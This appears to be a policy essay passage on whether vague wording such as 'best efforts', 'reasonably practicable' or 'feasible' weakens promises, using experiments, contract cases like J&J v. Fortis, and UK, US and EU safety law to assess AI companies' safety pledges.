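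### Experiments on vague messages and plain promises

Laboratory experiments can hold everything except the language constant. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) had pairs of students decide whether to contribute to a joint project whose value was low, medium or high. Only one student in each pair, the leader, knew the value. The leader chose first and could send a message about it. The follower saw the choice and the message before deciding.

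The leader was tempted to mislead the follower when the value was medium. Each player then earned 90 points if both contributed and 40 if neither did, but a player who held back while the other contributed earned 100. A follower who knew the value was medium therefore had a reason to hold back. At the high value, contributing always earned a player more than holding back, so the leader wanted the follower to believe the value was high.

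In one version of the game, leaders had to name a single value, and when the true value was medium, they named a false one 72% of the time. In another version, they could also send a vague message, such as "medium or high", or a blank one. When the value was medium in that version, they named a false value 32% of the time and sent a vague or blank message 40% of the time. When the value was high, they usually said so. A vague message was therefore a sign that the value was probably not high, but followers mostly missed it. When the leader contributed and said "medium or high", 71% of followers contributed too, although the value was high in only 7% of those cases.

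If companies behave like the students in the experiment, one with strong safeguards will describe them exactly, while one with weak safeguards will write "robust" and readers will not be suspicious enough. Vague promises would then accompany worse conduct, but the weak safeguards would cause the vague wording rather than result from it. The experiment is limited evidence here because its messages described facts rather than made promises, and each version of the game had only four independent groups of students.

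*Promises on the go*, a field study at a German cafeteria, tested actual promises. Students received €4 and promised to pay back at least half. Although they faced no foreseeable consequences for breaking their word, 63% kept it, while only 22% paid money back in a group that had just decided whether to return any. So a precise promise can change behaviour without enforcement, at least among individuals with a few euros at stake. A company is under more financial pressure, and the managers who must keep a promise may not be the ones who made it.

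### What a proper test would need

Researchers could adapt the cafeteria experiment to test wording directly. One group of students could promise to return at least €2, a second to return "a fair share", and a third to "try" to return some money. Researchers would then compare how much each group returned rather than how many students kept their promise, because someone who returned 50 cents might sincerely call it a fair share.

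Researchers can't randomly assign the wording of AI companies' promises, so a study of real pledges would have to account for several distortions. One is that broken promises are easier to spot when they are precise. Suppose companies make 100 precise promises and 100 vague ones, and break 40 of each. If outsiders notice 30 of the broken precise promises but only 5 of the broken vague ones, companies will appear to have kept 70% of their precise promises and 95% of their vague ones. The study by Wang and colleagues has a different bias, because it counts a promise as unkept until the company publishes proof.

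Companies also choose which promises to make precise. They may give numbers where the work is easy or already finished, as with encryption, and they would mostly keep such promises however they worded them. A fair comparison would therefore match vague and precise promises by subject and difficulty. It would use the original texts, so that deleted promises still counted, and have someone who did not know the outcomes classify the wording. It would also need evidence of what companies did, not only what they published. Stelling and colleagues suggest comparing published frameworks with model reports, case studies and interviews.

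No published study appears to have isolated the effect of wording on whether AI pledges are kept. An auditor with access to Google DeepMind's records could test this by checking whether the company updated its safety cases less often after its framework changed "will" to "may", though a change in staff or methods might also explain a difference.

The Joint Commitment allows a small test that needs less access, because it sets a firm deadline for hiring an auditor and a hedged one for the board committee's meeting. If all six signatories hire auditors on time but only three hold the meeting, that would be weak evidence that the hedge mattered. The two tasks differ in difficulty, and six companies are too few to settle the question.

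## How do courts enforce "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" in contracts?

American courts have dealt with contracts that promise "best efforts" since at least 1840. They treat the promise as a binding duty, and breaking it can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the adjective before "efforts" often matters less to them than lawyers expect. The standard the contract sets for measuring effort and the evidence in the company's internal documents usually matter more.

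### The ladder that many courts reject

Lawyers who negotiate contracts commonly rank efforts clauses from strict to lenient. *Is This Really the Best We Can Do?* (Thau, 2021) sets out five levels described by a committee of the American Bar Association. The last column below applies each level to a promise to have outsiders test an AI model before release.

| Wording | What it is supposed to require | What that might mean for outside testing |
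|---|---|---|
| Best efforts | Essentially everything in the party's power | Pay whatever testers ask and delay the release for months if necessary |
| Reasonable best efforts | Somewhat less, though perhaps still a lot | Pay a premium and accept a shorter delay |
| Reasonable efforts | Nothing beyond what is typical in the circumstances | Do what developers normally do to find testers |
| Commercially reasonable efforts | Nothing that would harm the business, such as large unforeseen spending | Look for testers, but keep the launch date if moving it would be costly |
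| Good faith efforts | Honesty and fair dealing | Make a sincere attempt |

Lawyers spend hours negotiating whether a contract says "best efforts" or "reasonable efforts", but most American jurisdictions, including New York and Delaware, don't recognise a difference. Delaware's position matters because more than 66% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there. Its courts have read both "best efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts" as a duty to take all reasonable steps, according to the law firm Cooley. New York courts also equate "best" with "reasonable", but they let a party under a "commercially reasonable" clause protect its own business interests.

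Adams, in *Interpreting and Drafting Efforts Provisions*, thinks American courts are right to reject the ladder. He argues that it is unreasonable to require someone to do more than is reasonable, that nobody could tell how much more they had to do, and that the meanings lawyers give these phrases conflict with ordinary English. He advises drafters to always write "reasonable efforts" and to make the rest of the sentence less vague.

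Thau wants courts to use a sliding scale. He argues that a court that ignores the difference between "best efforts" and "reasonable efforts" departs from what the parties intended. He imagines a teenager whose mother offers him a puppy if he uses either standard of effort to get straight As. Most people would tell the teenager to choose "reasonable efforts", and he would be surprised to learn that most courts see no difference.

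Adams's first objection is weaker than it sounds, because there is often more than one reasonable thing to do, and a contract can require one or all of them. His objection about uncertainty is harder to answer. A judge can ask what a sensible developer would have done to find a tester, but has little basis for deciding how much further a developer doing its "best" would have gone. Until more American courts side with Thau, a company that promises "best efforts" has probably not promised much more than one that promises "reasonable efforts".

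### What the duty has cost

Without an efforts clause, trying hard is usually no defence to a claim of breach. Thau recounts an 1874 case in which Minnesota's highest court held a builder in breach for failing to put up a building on a plot of quicksand. Efforts clauses protect people from that kind of outcome. A Delaware judge observed in *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018) that parties to a merger generally promise results when the matter is within their control and efforts when it depends on others. An AI company that followed this convention would promise outright to hold a board meeting, but would promise only efforts to recruit an independent tester.

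*Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing* (1979), a federal appeals case under New York law, shows that a "best efforts" clause can bind a company even when it is losing money. Falstaff had bought the Ballantine beer brand, agreeing to pay the seller 50 cents for every barrel sold over six years and to use its "best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales". Falstaff was losing money, and after a new investor took control, the company cut Ballantine's advertising sharply and sales fell steeply. The court accepted that Falstaff did not have to spend itself into bankruptcy, but held that it could not pursue its own profit without fair consideration for Ballantine's sales.

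The court also made the seller's case easier to prove. The seller only had to show that Falstaff did not care about Ballantine's sales volume, not identify the steps Falstaff should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant to promote sales without financial disaster. Shifting the burden of proof in a similar way for AI promises would help outsiders considerably.

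In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), a buyer no longer wanted a merger after energy prices fell. The deal could close only if the buyer's tax lawyers certified that one step would be tax-free, and they refused. The trial judge asked whether the buyer had done anything to obstruct the lawyers and found that it had not. Delaware's Supreme Court thought this test too lenient, because the buyer had promised "commercially reasonable" and "reasonable best" efforts, which required it to take all reasonable steps to help. The buyer still won because the court accepted that the lawyers would have refused anyway. A company can therefore neglect its duty and owe nothing if more effort would not have changed the result.

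In *Akorn*, the seller failed to make the efforts it had promised. Fresenius had agreed to buy Akorn, a generic drug maker, for about $4.3 billion, and Akorn had promised to use commercially reasonable efforts to run its business normally until the sale closed. Instead, Akorn cancelled regular audits and did not fix serious problems with the reliability of its laboratory data. The judge held that this breach, along with other failures, entitled Fresenius to terminate the deal. Akorn's shareholders lost the sale, which was probably worse for them than ordinary damages would have been.

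Some efforts clauses are too vague to enforce. In *Ehringer v. McData* (2011), McData had bought a business and promised its best efforts to promote, market and sell certain products. A federal appeals court applying Texas law held that a best-efforts promise needs some goal or guideline to measure the effort against, and found none in the contract. Because the promise was unenforceable, the seller's claim that McData had made it fraudulently failed too. Thau notes that only some courts insist on objective criteria. Falstaff's "high volume of sales" was also imprecise, but a judge could at least count sales.

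An AI company's promise to use "best efforts to develop AI safely" could fail in the same way as McData's, even in a signed contract. A promise to use "best efforts to have outsiders test every model before release" would be less likely to fail, because the judge would know what the effort was meant to achieve.

### Measured against whom?

Many recent American disputes concern earnouts, parts of a purchase price that the buyer pays only if the business later reaches agreed milestones. Sellers worry that the buyer will neglect the business to avoid paying, so they ask for an efforts clause. The contract can compare the buyer's effort with how it treats its own similar products (an inward-facing standard) or with what similar companies would do (an outward-facing standard).

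Inward-facing standards usually favour the buyer, because a company with lax habits can meet them easily. But they can be demanding when the buyer is an industry leader, as Justice LeGrow points out in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026). The 2023 White House promise to guard model weights like trade secrets is also inward-facing.

#### Johnson & Johnson's robots

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion in cash and up to $2.35 billion in earnouts. For the milestones that depended on regulatory clearance, J&J promised efforts in line with its "usual practice" for "priority medical device products". Velys, J&J's own orthopaedic robot, was the only such product anyone identified. The court could therefore compare J&J's treatment of Velys with its treatment of iPlatform, the Auris robot that most of these milestones concerned.

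Within days of closing, J&J launched Project Manhattan, a contest between iPlatform and Verb, a rival robot that J&J was developing with a partner. More than 80 Auris staff stopped their planned work to prepare an early prototype for difficult procedures. iPlatform won, but J&J then decided to combine the two robots, although an internal forecast put the delay at a year. It also stopped offering staff bonuses for reaching the original milestones. J&J did not put Velys through any of this. It shelved iPlatform in 2021 without having submitted it for approval, and paid none of the earnouts.

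J&J argued that the contract let it consider ten factors, including competition and expected profit, in deciding how much effort to make. LeGrow accepted that these factors gave J&J some freedom to choose among reasonable routes to a milestone, but they did not allow it to do things that would predictably stop iPlatform from reaching the milestones. Otherwise, the promise to treat the robot as a priority would have meant nothing.

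That freedom did protect J&J when it missed a milestone for Monarch, another Auris robot. After a patient died in a study of a catheter intended for Monarch, J&J tried to persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new clinical trial was unnecessary. The FDA disagreed, and J&J missed the deadline. The trial court called J&J's handling of Monarch "flawed" but still commercially reasonable, because persuading the FDA would have saved time. J&J had tried to reach the milestone and failed, which an efforts clause permits.

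In September 2024 the trial court awarded Auris's former shareholders about $1 billion, including $900 million for breach of contract. It calculated the contract damages by multiplying each missed iPlatform payment by the chance of approval that the parties had expected at the time of the merger:

- The first milestone was worth $400 million and had a 75% chance, which gives $300 million.
- Five later milestones were worth $150 million each and had an 80% chance, which gives $600 million.

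In January 2026, Delaware's Supreme Court removed the $300 million and upheld the rest. The contract tied every regulatory milestone to "510(k)" clearance, a route for devices similar to those already on the market. After the merger, the FDA closed that route for first-generation surgical robots like iPlatform. The trial judge had treated another kind of clearance as sufficient for the first milestone, but the Supreme Court refused to rewrite the contract. The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the sellers' law firm. That includes about $61 million for fraud, because J&J's chief executive had described one Monarch milestone as nearly certain without mentioning the patient's death.

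The vague term "commercially reasonable efforts" therefore served the sellers better than the precise term "510(k)", because it still had meaning after the rules changed. The reference to 510(k) left them with nothing for the largest iPlatform milestone. A promise to run one named AI safety test could likewise stop being useful if that test is replaced.

LeGrow also discusses a 1948 case in which a contract allowed an underwriter to cancel a sale whenever, in its "absolute judgment", market conditions made the sale inadvisable. The court held that the underwriter still had to use this power honestly and in good faith. In a Delaware contract, "as we deem appropriate" would therefore not give a company unlimited discretion.

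#### When no other company is quite alike

In *Shareholder Representative Services v. Alexion*, the court applied an outward-facing standard. Alexion bought Syntimmune, which was developing a drug for autoimmune diseases, for $400 million upfront and up to $800 million in milestone payments. According to Justia's summary, Alexion had to put in the same efforts as a similarly situated company would for seven years. It abandoned the drug after about three years, a few months after AstraZeneca bought Alexion and began looking for savings.

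According to *Earnouts* (2024), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, the court could not find a real company in the same position as Alexion, so it asked what a hypothetical one would have done. The court found that Alexion had breached its duty. The law firm Goodwin (2025) stresses that the contract did not measure Alexion's efforts by the company's own business priorities. A later ruling awarded more than $180 million for the breach.

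A seller can also lose at the outset under an outward-facing standard. In a 2024 case against Philips, the contract required the efforts normal for a medical device company of similar size and revenue. Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Claim for Breach of Commercial Reasonableness Provision* (2025) explains that the court dismissed the claim because a seller suing under such a clause has to compare the buyer with at least one similar company. That comparison may be difficult when rival companies keep their development work secret, as AI developers often do.

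#### A case the buyer won

Cephalon bought Ception in 2010 for its only real asset, an antibody that might treat both a type of asthma and an inflammation of the oesophagus. It paid $250 million upfront and promised up to $200 million more for each use that regulators approved. Teva later took over Cephalon, won approval for the asthma treatment and paid the $200 million. Neither company got approval for the oesophagus treatment, and Ception's former shareholders sued.

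In *Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc*, Judge Glasscock (2024) ruled for the buyer, Cephalon. The contract gave Cephalon "complete discretion" over the drug but required it to make the efforts that a company with similar resources and expertise would make. The sellers pointed to large drug companies that had continued to work on oesophagus treatments. Glasscock found it "unworkable" to judge Cephalon against those companies, because none of them faced the same conditions. He asked whether a reasonable company in Cephalon's position, acting in its own interest, would have continued.

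The evidence suggested that it wouldn't have. In the main trial, patients on a placebo reported improvement too. Cephalon then spent more than $7.5 million on the treatment and took three proposals to the FDA, which rejected them all. In 2017 a consultant hired by Teva concluded that a new trial would probably fail. The sellers had to prove that stopping was unreasonable, and they could not. The Delaware Supreme Court (2025) affirmed the decision.

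Both J&J and Teva had internal messages that looked bad in court. When J&J's chief executive asked why the combined robot seemed less valuable, the chief financial officer replied that the value improved "when you consider what will also happen with" the earnout. This helped the sellers win because J&J's contract barred it from considering the cost of the earnouts. At Teva, a programme leader wrote that the $200 million payment might be the "killer" for the oesophagus treatment. That message did not win the case for the sellers, because Glasscock read Cephalon's contract as allowing the buyer to count the milestone payment as a cost like any other.

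Suppose a buyer must spend $100 million to finish developing a drug that has a 30% chance of approval and would then earn $500 million. By continuing, the buyer gains $50 million on average (0.3 × 500 − 100 = 50). If approval also triggers a $200 million payment to the sellers, the buyer instead loses $10 million on average (0.3 × (500 − 200) − 100 = −10). Under Glasscock's reading, the buyer may then stop, but under J&J's contract it could not use the payment as a reason to stop.

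AI companies rarely specify which costs count when they hedge a commitment. For example, Meta promises to protect its most dangerous models as far as is "commercially practicable", but that wording leaves unclear whether Meta may count the revenue it would lose by delaying a release. If so, the promise could be weakest for the most profitable models.

### English courts and the ladder

English contracts usually use "endeavours" instead of "efforts", and English courts treat "reasonable endeavours" as less demanding than "best endeavours". According to Cooley, a party that promises reasonable endeavours generally has to take only one reasonable course of action and may weigh its own commercial interests. A party that promises best endeavours must take all the steps in its power, even if they cause substantial losses.

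*Jet2 v Blackpool Airport* (2012) concerned how much loss a party must accept. The airport had promised to use its best endeavours to promote Jet2's low-cost flights. It handled early and late flights for about four years, then refused to continue because opening outside normal hours was losing it money. The Court of Appeal held by two to one that the airport had broken its promise, because low-cost airlines depend on such flights and the airport could not refuse them merely to save money. Lord Justice Moore-Bick held that courts can enforce a promise whose exact limits are hard to define in advance, unlike one with no definite content.

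*RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024) set a limit on what reasonable endeavours can require. RTI owed a shipowner payments in US dollars, but American sanctions on RTI's parent company threatened to delay them. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any extra cost. The shipowner refused and suspended its services under a clause that applied only to problems it could not overcome by "reasonable endeavours". The UK Supreme Court decided that reasonable endeavours did not require the shipowner to accept something different from what the contract promised, even if the offer was sensible.

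Delaware's judges reasoned similarly about J&J's first milestone. An efforts clause affects how hard a party must work towards the agreed result, but it does not let a court substitute an equally good one.

### Which of these conditions does an AI pledge lack?

Auris's former shareholders could enforce a vague promise because they had the right to sue, access to J&J's internal documents, a benchmark for judging J&J's conduct, and a remedy worth pursuing. AI pledges often provide a benchmark but generally lack the other three.

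J&J made its promise to particular people, and the contract let a company called Fortis Advisors act for them. They stood to gain as much as $2.35 billion, enough to justify an expensive lawsuit. The companies that signed the Seoul pledge did not make their promises to anyone in particular. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 is closer to a contract because the US president also signed it, but a contract would not normally be described as "morally binding". Customers and investors may be able to sue over a company's public statements on grounds other than contract law.

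The two sides in the J&J case produced more than 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses for 78 days before trial. Without this process, the sellers would probably never have seen the chief financial officer's remark. They knew that iPlatform had missed its milestones, but they needed internal records to show why. People who read an AI company's safety framework have no such access. The auditors required by the Joint Commitment may see more, but the companies hire them, and nobody has announced that outsiders will be able to demand their findings.

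A critic can more easily compare one developer's published safeguards with another's, or a company's treatment of its latest model with its treatment of earlier ones. Comparing actual conduct would still require internal records. An outward-facing standard also becomes less demanding if the whole industry relaxes its safeguards, which is the danger with competitor clauses.

The remedy is probably the hardest part to reproduce in AI safety pledges. The J&J contract set a payment for every milestone, so the court could calculate damages for a failure of effort. No pledge specifies an amount owed for releasing an untested model, and most of the harm might fall on people who never dealt with the company.

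Contract litigation is also slow. Fortis sued J&J in October 2020 and got its final judgment in January 2026. The Alexion case also began in 2020, and the parties were still disputing how to calculate interest in August 2026 (Zurn, 2026, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*). Shareholders can still be compensated years later, but a ruling five years after a dangerous model's release could do little about any harm the model had already caused. Enforcing a promise of testing would therefore require someone with the power to intervene before release.

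## How do regulators and courts apply "reasonably practicable", "feasible" and "appropriate"?

British employers must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". This is the main duty that British safety inspectors enforce, and although it is hedged, they can order a company to stop dangerous work before anyone gets hurt. American workplace law uses "feasible" for a similar purpose, and European data protection law uses "appropriate". AI pledges contain much the same words, but regulators and judges have had to apply the legal versions to real companies, in some cases since the 1940s. They have given quite different answers on how far cost is an excuse and who must prove it.

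### A roof fall and the meaning of "reasonably practicable"

The leading British case concerned a miner named Edwards, who died when the supports of an underground roadway gave way. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines, argued that shoring up every roadway in every mine would be too expensive. But the Board had to shore up only the roadways that needed it, as the blog post *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2010) explains. A company therefore can't show that a precaution is too expensive by citing the cost of a much larger one.

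The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of these roadways secure. According to a note on the case by the charity CASCAIDr (2017), this duty was absolute, and an owner could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach.

Lord Justice Asquith explained what the defence required in a passage of *Edwards v National Coal Board* that lawyers still quote. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. An owner must therefore take a precaution even when the sacrifice slightly outweighs the risk, which an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would not require.

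"Reasonably practicable" is still more lenient than "physically possible", as Asquith pointed out. British courts also treat it as more lenient than "practicable" alone, a standard that leaves much less room for arguments about expense. In that usage, an AI company that promises safeguards "as far as practicable" has promised more than one that adds "reasonably", although few people drafting a pledge in California are likely to have intended this distinction.

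#### The employer must prove it

Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which covers most British workplaces. Section 40 makes the accused prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, even though breach of the duty is a crime and prosecutors normally have to prove every part of a crime.

In 1975, a member of Parliament asked the government to put the burden of proof back on the prosecution. Harold Walker, a minister at the Department of Employment, refused, replying that defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty" which precautions were practicable (Hansard, 1975). Employers can therefore present this reasoning in court, unless they have already neglected part of their duty by not doing it.

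Some trial courts later disagreed over whether section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal upheld it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* in 2002, which appears to have settled the conflict, according to *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*, a note by the law firm CMS.

Walker's argument applies well to AI developers. A developer that sincerely promises all reasonably practicable safeguards must have compared the safeguards it chose with the ones it rejected. Asking the developer to produce that comparison adds little work, whereas an outsider would have to reconstruct it from scratch.

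### Good practice comes before arithmetic

Few cases require the calculation that Asquith's scales suggest. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, looks first at what good practice requires. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* says this settles "the great majority of cases". HSE treats ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as the same test as the one in the Act.

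HSE finds good practice in approved codes, its own guidance, recognised standards and what the industry does. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guide for inspectors of hazardous sites such as chemical plants, calls good practice "the minimum compliance standard". A company must show that the practice it follows is relevant and up to date. It must also keep looking for improvements, because new technology can make a higher standard reasonably practicable. The duty is less strict for old equipment, since adding a safeguard to an existing plant may cost far more than designing it into a new one.

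This standard judges a firm by practices outside it, but guards against the gradual decline in safety that competitor clauses allow in AI safety frameworks. If three chemical firms stop inspecting their valves, the fourth can't use that to justify stopping too, because the codes and guidance still call for inspection and HSE can prosecute all four. An AI developer that compares itself with its rivals has no such minimum standard unless someone outside the industry has agreed to the practice it is measured against.

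Good practice can also become close to a rule. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Changes to the health and safety law* (2026), from April 2027 a business that follows an approved code will count as having complied with the country's workplace safety act, and regulators will be unable to take enforcement action on the matters the code covers. Industry, worker and employer organisations will be able to draft codes for a minister to approve. This gives businesses certainty, which small firms in particular may need. But a code could fall behind the technology and still protect everyone who follows it, and this risk would be greater in AI than in a field such as scaffolding.

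### How much must a company spend?

Calculations matter most where good practice is missing, out of date or a poor fit. Suppose an accident at a plant would kill twelve people and has a 1-in-20,000 chance of happening each year. The plant will run for another thirty years, and a £300,000 measure would remove the risk. The measure would prevent 12 × 30 ÷ 20,000 = 0.018 expected deaths. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £36,000, so the measure costs more than eight times its benefit.

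Whether the company must install it depends on how large a disproportion counts as gross. HSE has no fixed formula and says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on the factors to consider. Its inspectors have rules of thumb, which originated in evidence to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in 1987. For risks to workers, costs can be up to three times the benefits before the disproportion is gross. For risks to the public, the multiple is two where the risk is low and ten where it is high.

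At a factor of 2, the company must spend up to £72,000. The measure costs more than that, so the company can leave it out. At a factor of 10, the limit rises to £360,000, and the company must install it. People who already face a high risk therefore get a precaution that people at low risk do not, even when it would save the same number of lives.

The £2 million is a round figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the total cost to society of a fatal injury at £2,264,000. Of this, £1,694,000 is the human cost, and the rest is mostly lost output and other financial costs. The inspectors' guide still gives an old figure of about £1 million. The table shows how the choice of figure affects the result.

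| Value of preventing one death | Benefit of the measure | Most the company must spend at a factor of 2 | Most it must spend at a factor of 10 | Must it spend £300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000,000 (inspectors' guide) | £18,000 | £36,000 | £180,000 | No |
| £2,000,000 (round figure) | £36,000 | £72,000 | £360,000 | Only at a factor of 10 |
| £2,264,000 (current HSE value) | £40,752 | £81,504 | £407,520 | Only at a factor of 10 |

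HSE also discounts future safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year. That reduces the current benefit from £40,752 to about £33,000, and the measure still narrowly passes at a factor of 10.

#### The estimate that matters most

The largest uncertainty is usually the chance of the accident. In its guide for inspectors, HSE warns that estimates of frequency can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the true chance in the example were 1 in 2,000 a year, the benefit at the current value would be £407,520. The measure would be worth more than it cost, and the company would have to install it whatever the disproportion factor. At 1 in 200,000, the benefit would be about £4,000, and the company could refuse even at a disproportion factor of 10. An operator that wanted to avoid the expense would therefore have more to gain from disputing the accident rate than from disputing the meaning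 of "gross".

HSE partly answers this. It expects companies to estimate risks cautiously and not to inflate costs by pricing an unnecessarily elaborate solution. Any savings to the company, such as less damage to the plant, reduce the cost used in the comparison. Companies should also test how the result changes under different assumptions. Where the uncertainty is large or the worst case would affect many people, inspectors expect a company to take measures that appear reasonable without waiting for a conclusive calculation.

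An AI developer would find this calculation much harder to do honestly than a chemical company, which can at least look up how often valves fail. Suppose six weeks of outside testing would cost a developer £50 million in delay and remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a thousand people, the testing prevents 0.1 expected deaths, worth about £226,000, and the developer can skip it even at a factor of 10. If it would kill a million people, the benefit is about £226 million, and the developer must do the testing at any factor. There are no accident records to show which death toll is closer, or whether the 1-in-10,000 figure is right.

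Gross disproportion is still useful in these conditions because a company has a reason to underestimate the danger when it makes the estimate and other people bear the risk. Requiring the company to spend several times the apparent benefit corrects for some of that bias. But it corrects very little if the estimate is wrong by a factor of a thousand, so an inspector's power to reject the estimate probably matters more than the multiplier.

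### Brussels objects to the qualifier

In 2005 the European Commission took the United Kingdom to the EU's Court of Justice over the words "so far as is reasonably practicable" in its workplace safety law. A 1989 EU directive required employers to ensure the safety and health of workers in every aspect related to their work. According to HSE's summary, the Commission argued that Britain had implemented the directive defectively by adding a qualification that the directive did not contain.

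This case directly tested whether a hedge in itself makes a duty too weak, and the Commission lost in June 2007. According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the court held that the directive set a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability. The directive did not require employers to be liable for accidents that were not their fault, and the Commission had not shown that the British defence breached it.

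Bill Callaghan, chair of Britain's Health and Safety Commission, welcomed the outcome in HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), but the victory was narrower than that title suggests. McDonald's *Being reasonable*, an article for lawyers, stresses that the European Commission lost because it had not made a clear enough argument backed by evidence. Advocate General Mengozzi, who advised the court, also supported dismissing the case, but his opinion left doubts about clauses that allow employers a defence beyond technical impossibility. On that view, a law could excuse an employer who had no way to remove a danger, but perhaps not one who found removing it too expensive.

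The Commission had compared two texts and objected to the extra words in one of them. It would have needed to show that those words led British employers to do less, which it couldn't do by comparing texts. Critics who infer from "reasonable" or "appropriate" that an AI pledge is worthless have the same problem, though their case is stronger when the pledge also lacks a regulator.

### Can a hedged duty become too strict?

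The main complaint about "reasonably practicable" in Britain today is that it requires too much. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), an independent review that the prime minister commissioned, found that the principle sometimes leads regulators and operators in the nuclear industry to keep reducing risks even when the benefit is negligible, and that operators are reluctant to defend their judgement that they have done enough.

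The Office for Nuclear Regulation's radiation target for people living outside a nuclear site is 0.02 millisieverts a year, which corresponds to a yearly risk of death of one in a million. HSE treats that risk as "broadly acceptable" for a member of the public, which means that regulators will not usually press for further reductions. The standard model of radiation harm assumes that the risk of a fatal cancer rises by 5 percentage points for every sievert of exposure, however small the dose. Dividing one in a million by 5% per sievert gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts.

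The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08, four times the target. Operators may fall short of the target if going further is not reasonably practicable, and must go beyond it if they reasonably can. The Taskforce considers such targets far too cautious. Its critics could reply that passengers choose to fly, while people who live near a reactor may have had no say in it.

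The Taskforce proposed dropping gross disproportion and asking simply what is proportionate to the level of risk. This proposal has some judicial support. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a judge in Britain's highest court called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on a statute that asks only what was reasonably practicable. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, quotes this passage with approval. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had urged the Taskforce to adopt a test almost identical to the one the Taskforce recommended.

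Ministers accepted the principle of the recommendation but chose a smaller change. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, after a consultation by the summer, and to finalise any changes before the end of 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports an assessment by the Centre for British Progress that there had been significant progress on only ten of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations by late September, and that some clarifications, including how to define risk, were more than 90 days late.

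The Taskforce's job was to speed up construction, so it may have underrated what the caution achieved. Even so, its complaint is evidence against the view that hedged wording always favours the party under the duty. A nuclear operator can't open a plant until it persuades a regulator that it has done enough, so the operator seems to do more than it needs to when the wording is vague, because that is safer than arguing. An AI developer that judges its own compliance has the opposite incentive.

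### "Feasible" in American workplaces

American law gives cost a smaller role, at least for harmful substances. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the responsible agency, OSHA, to set the standard that best ensures "to the extent feasible" that no employee suffers material damage to health, even after a working lifetime of exposure. In 1978 OSHA used this power to limit cotton dust, which causes the disease brown lung. By one estimate, at least 35,000 current and retired mill workers, or one in twelve, had its most disabling form.

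The textile industry sued, arguing that OSHA should have shown a reasonable relationship between the limit's benefits and its cost, which the agency put at $656.5 million. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, used a dictionary definition of "feasible": "capable of being done". He reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health above every consideration except those that would make protecting it unachievable.

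Under this reading, cost matters only if the industry as a whole could not bear it. An expense that would close a few struggling mills would not by itself make a limit infeasible. OSHA had found that textile manufacturers could pay for the controls and remain profitable and competitive in the long run, and the court accepted this finding.

In the earlier example, a British inspector would ask whether the measure's £300,000 cost is grossly disproportionate to the 0.018 deaths it is expected to prevent. An American official setting a limit on a toxic substance would instead ask whether companies in the industry could install the measure and stay in business. If they could, they could not use the 8 to 1 ratio of cost to benefit as a defence.

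OSHA can't regulate every trace of a substance on this basis, however, because it must find a significant risk before it considers feasibility. In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court struck down a limit because the agency had not made that finding. The leading opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death clearly would not be significant, while a reasonable person might well think that one in a thousand was.

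#### From a vague statute to a number

OSHA interpreted the statute's "feasible" standard once for the whole industry and turned it into a numerical rule. For yarn manufacturing, the limit was 200 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift. Mill owners therefore did not have to interpret "feasible" themselves to know how much dust was legal.

The word "feasible" reappears in the rule. Employers must reduce dust levels through engineering controls, such as better ventilation, and changes in working practice, unless they can prove that these controls are not feasible. Even then, they must use the controls as far as they can and give workers respirators to protect them from the remaining dust. As in Britain, the employer has the burden of proof, but here an employer that meets it must still provide another safeguard.

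That last requirement would improve many AI commitments. A company that promises outside testing "where feasible" normally has no other duty when testing is not feasible. It could also promise to limit the release in that case to a small group of customers until a tester is available.

Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in the cotton dust case, thought that "to the extent feasible" was a "legislative mirage" that let members of Congress see whatever they wanted. He believed they had disagreed about how to balance lives against costs and had used the phrase to leave the decision to an agency. He would have held that part of the Act unconstitutional. But OSHA did make the decision when it set a limit. It gave its reasons in public and had to defend both the limit and the reasons in court against opponents with the money to challenge them.

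### "Appropriate" security after a hack

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires any organisation that controls personal data to take "appropriate" technical and organisational measures to protect it. What is appropriate depends on the state of the art, the cost, the nature of the data processing, and how likely and severe the risks to people are. Hackers can still break into the systems of an organisation that has taken great care.

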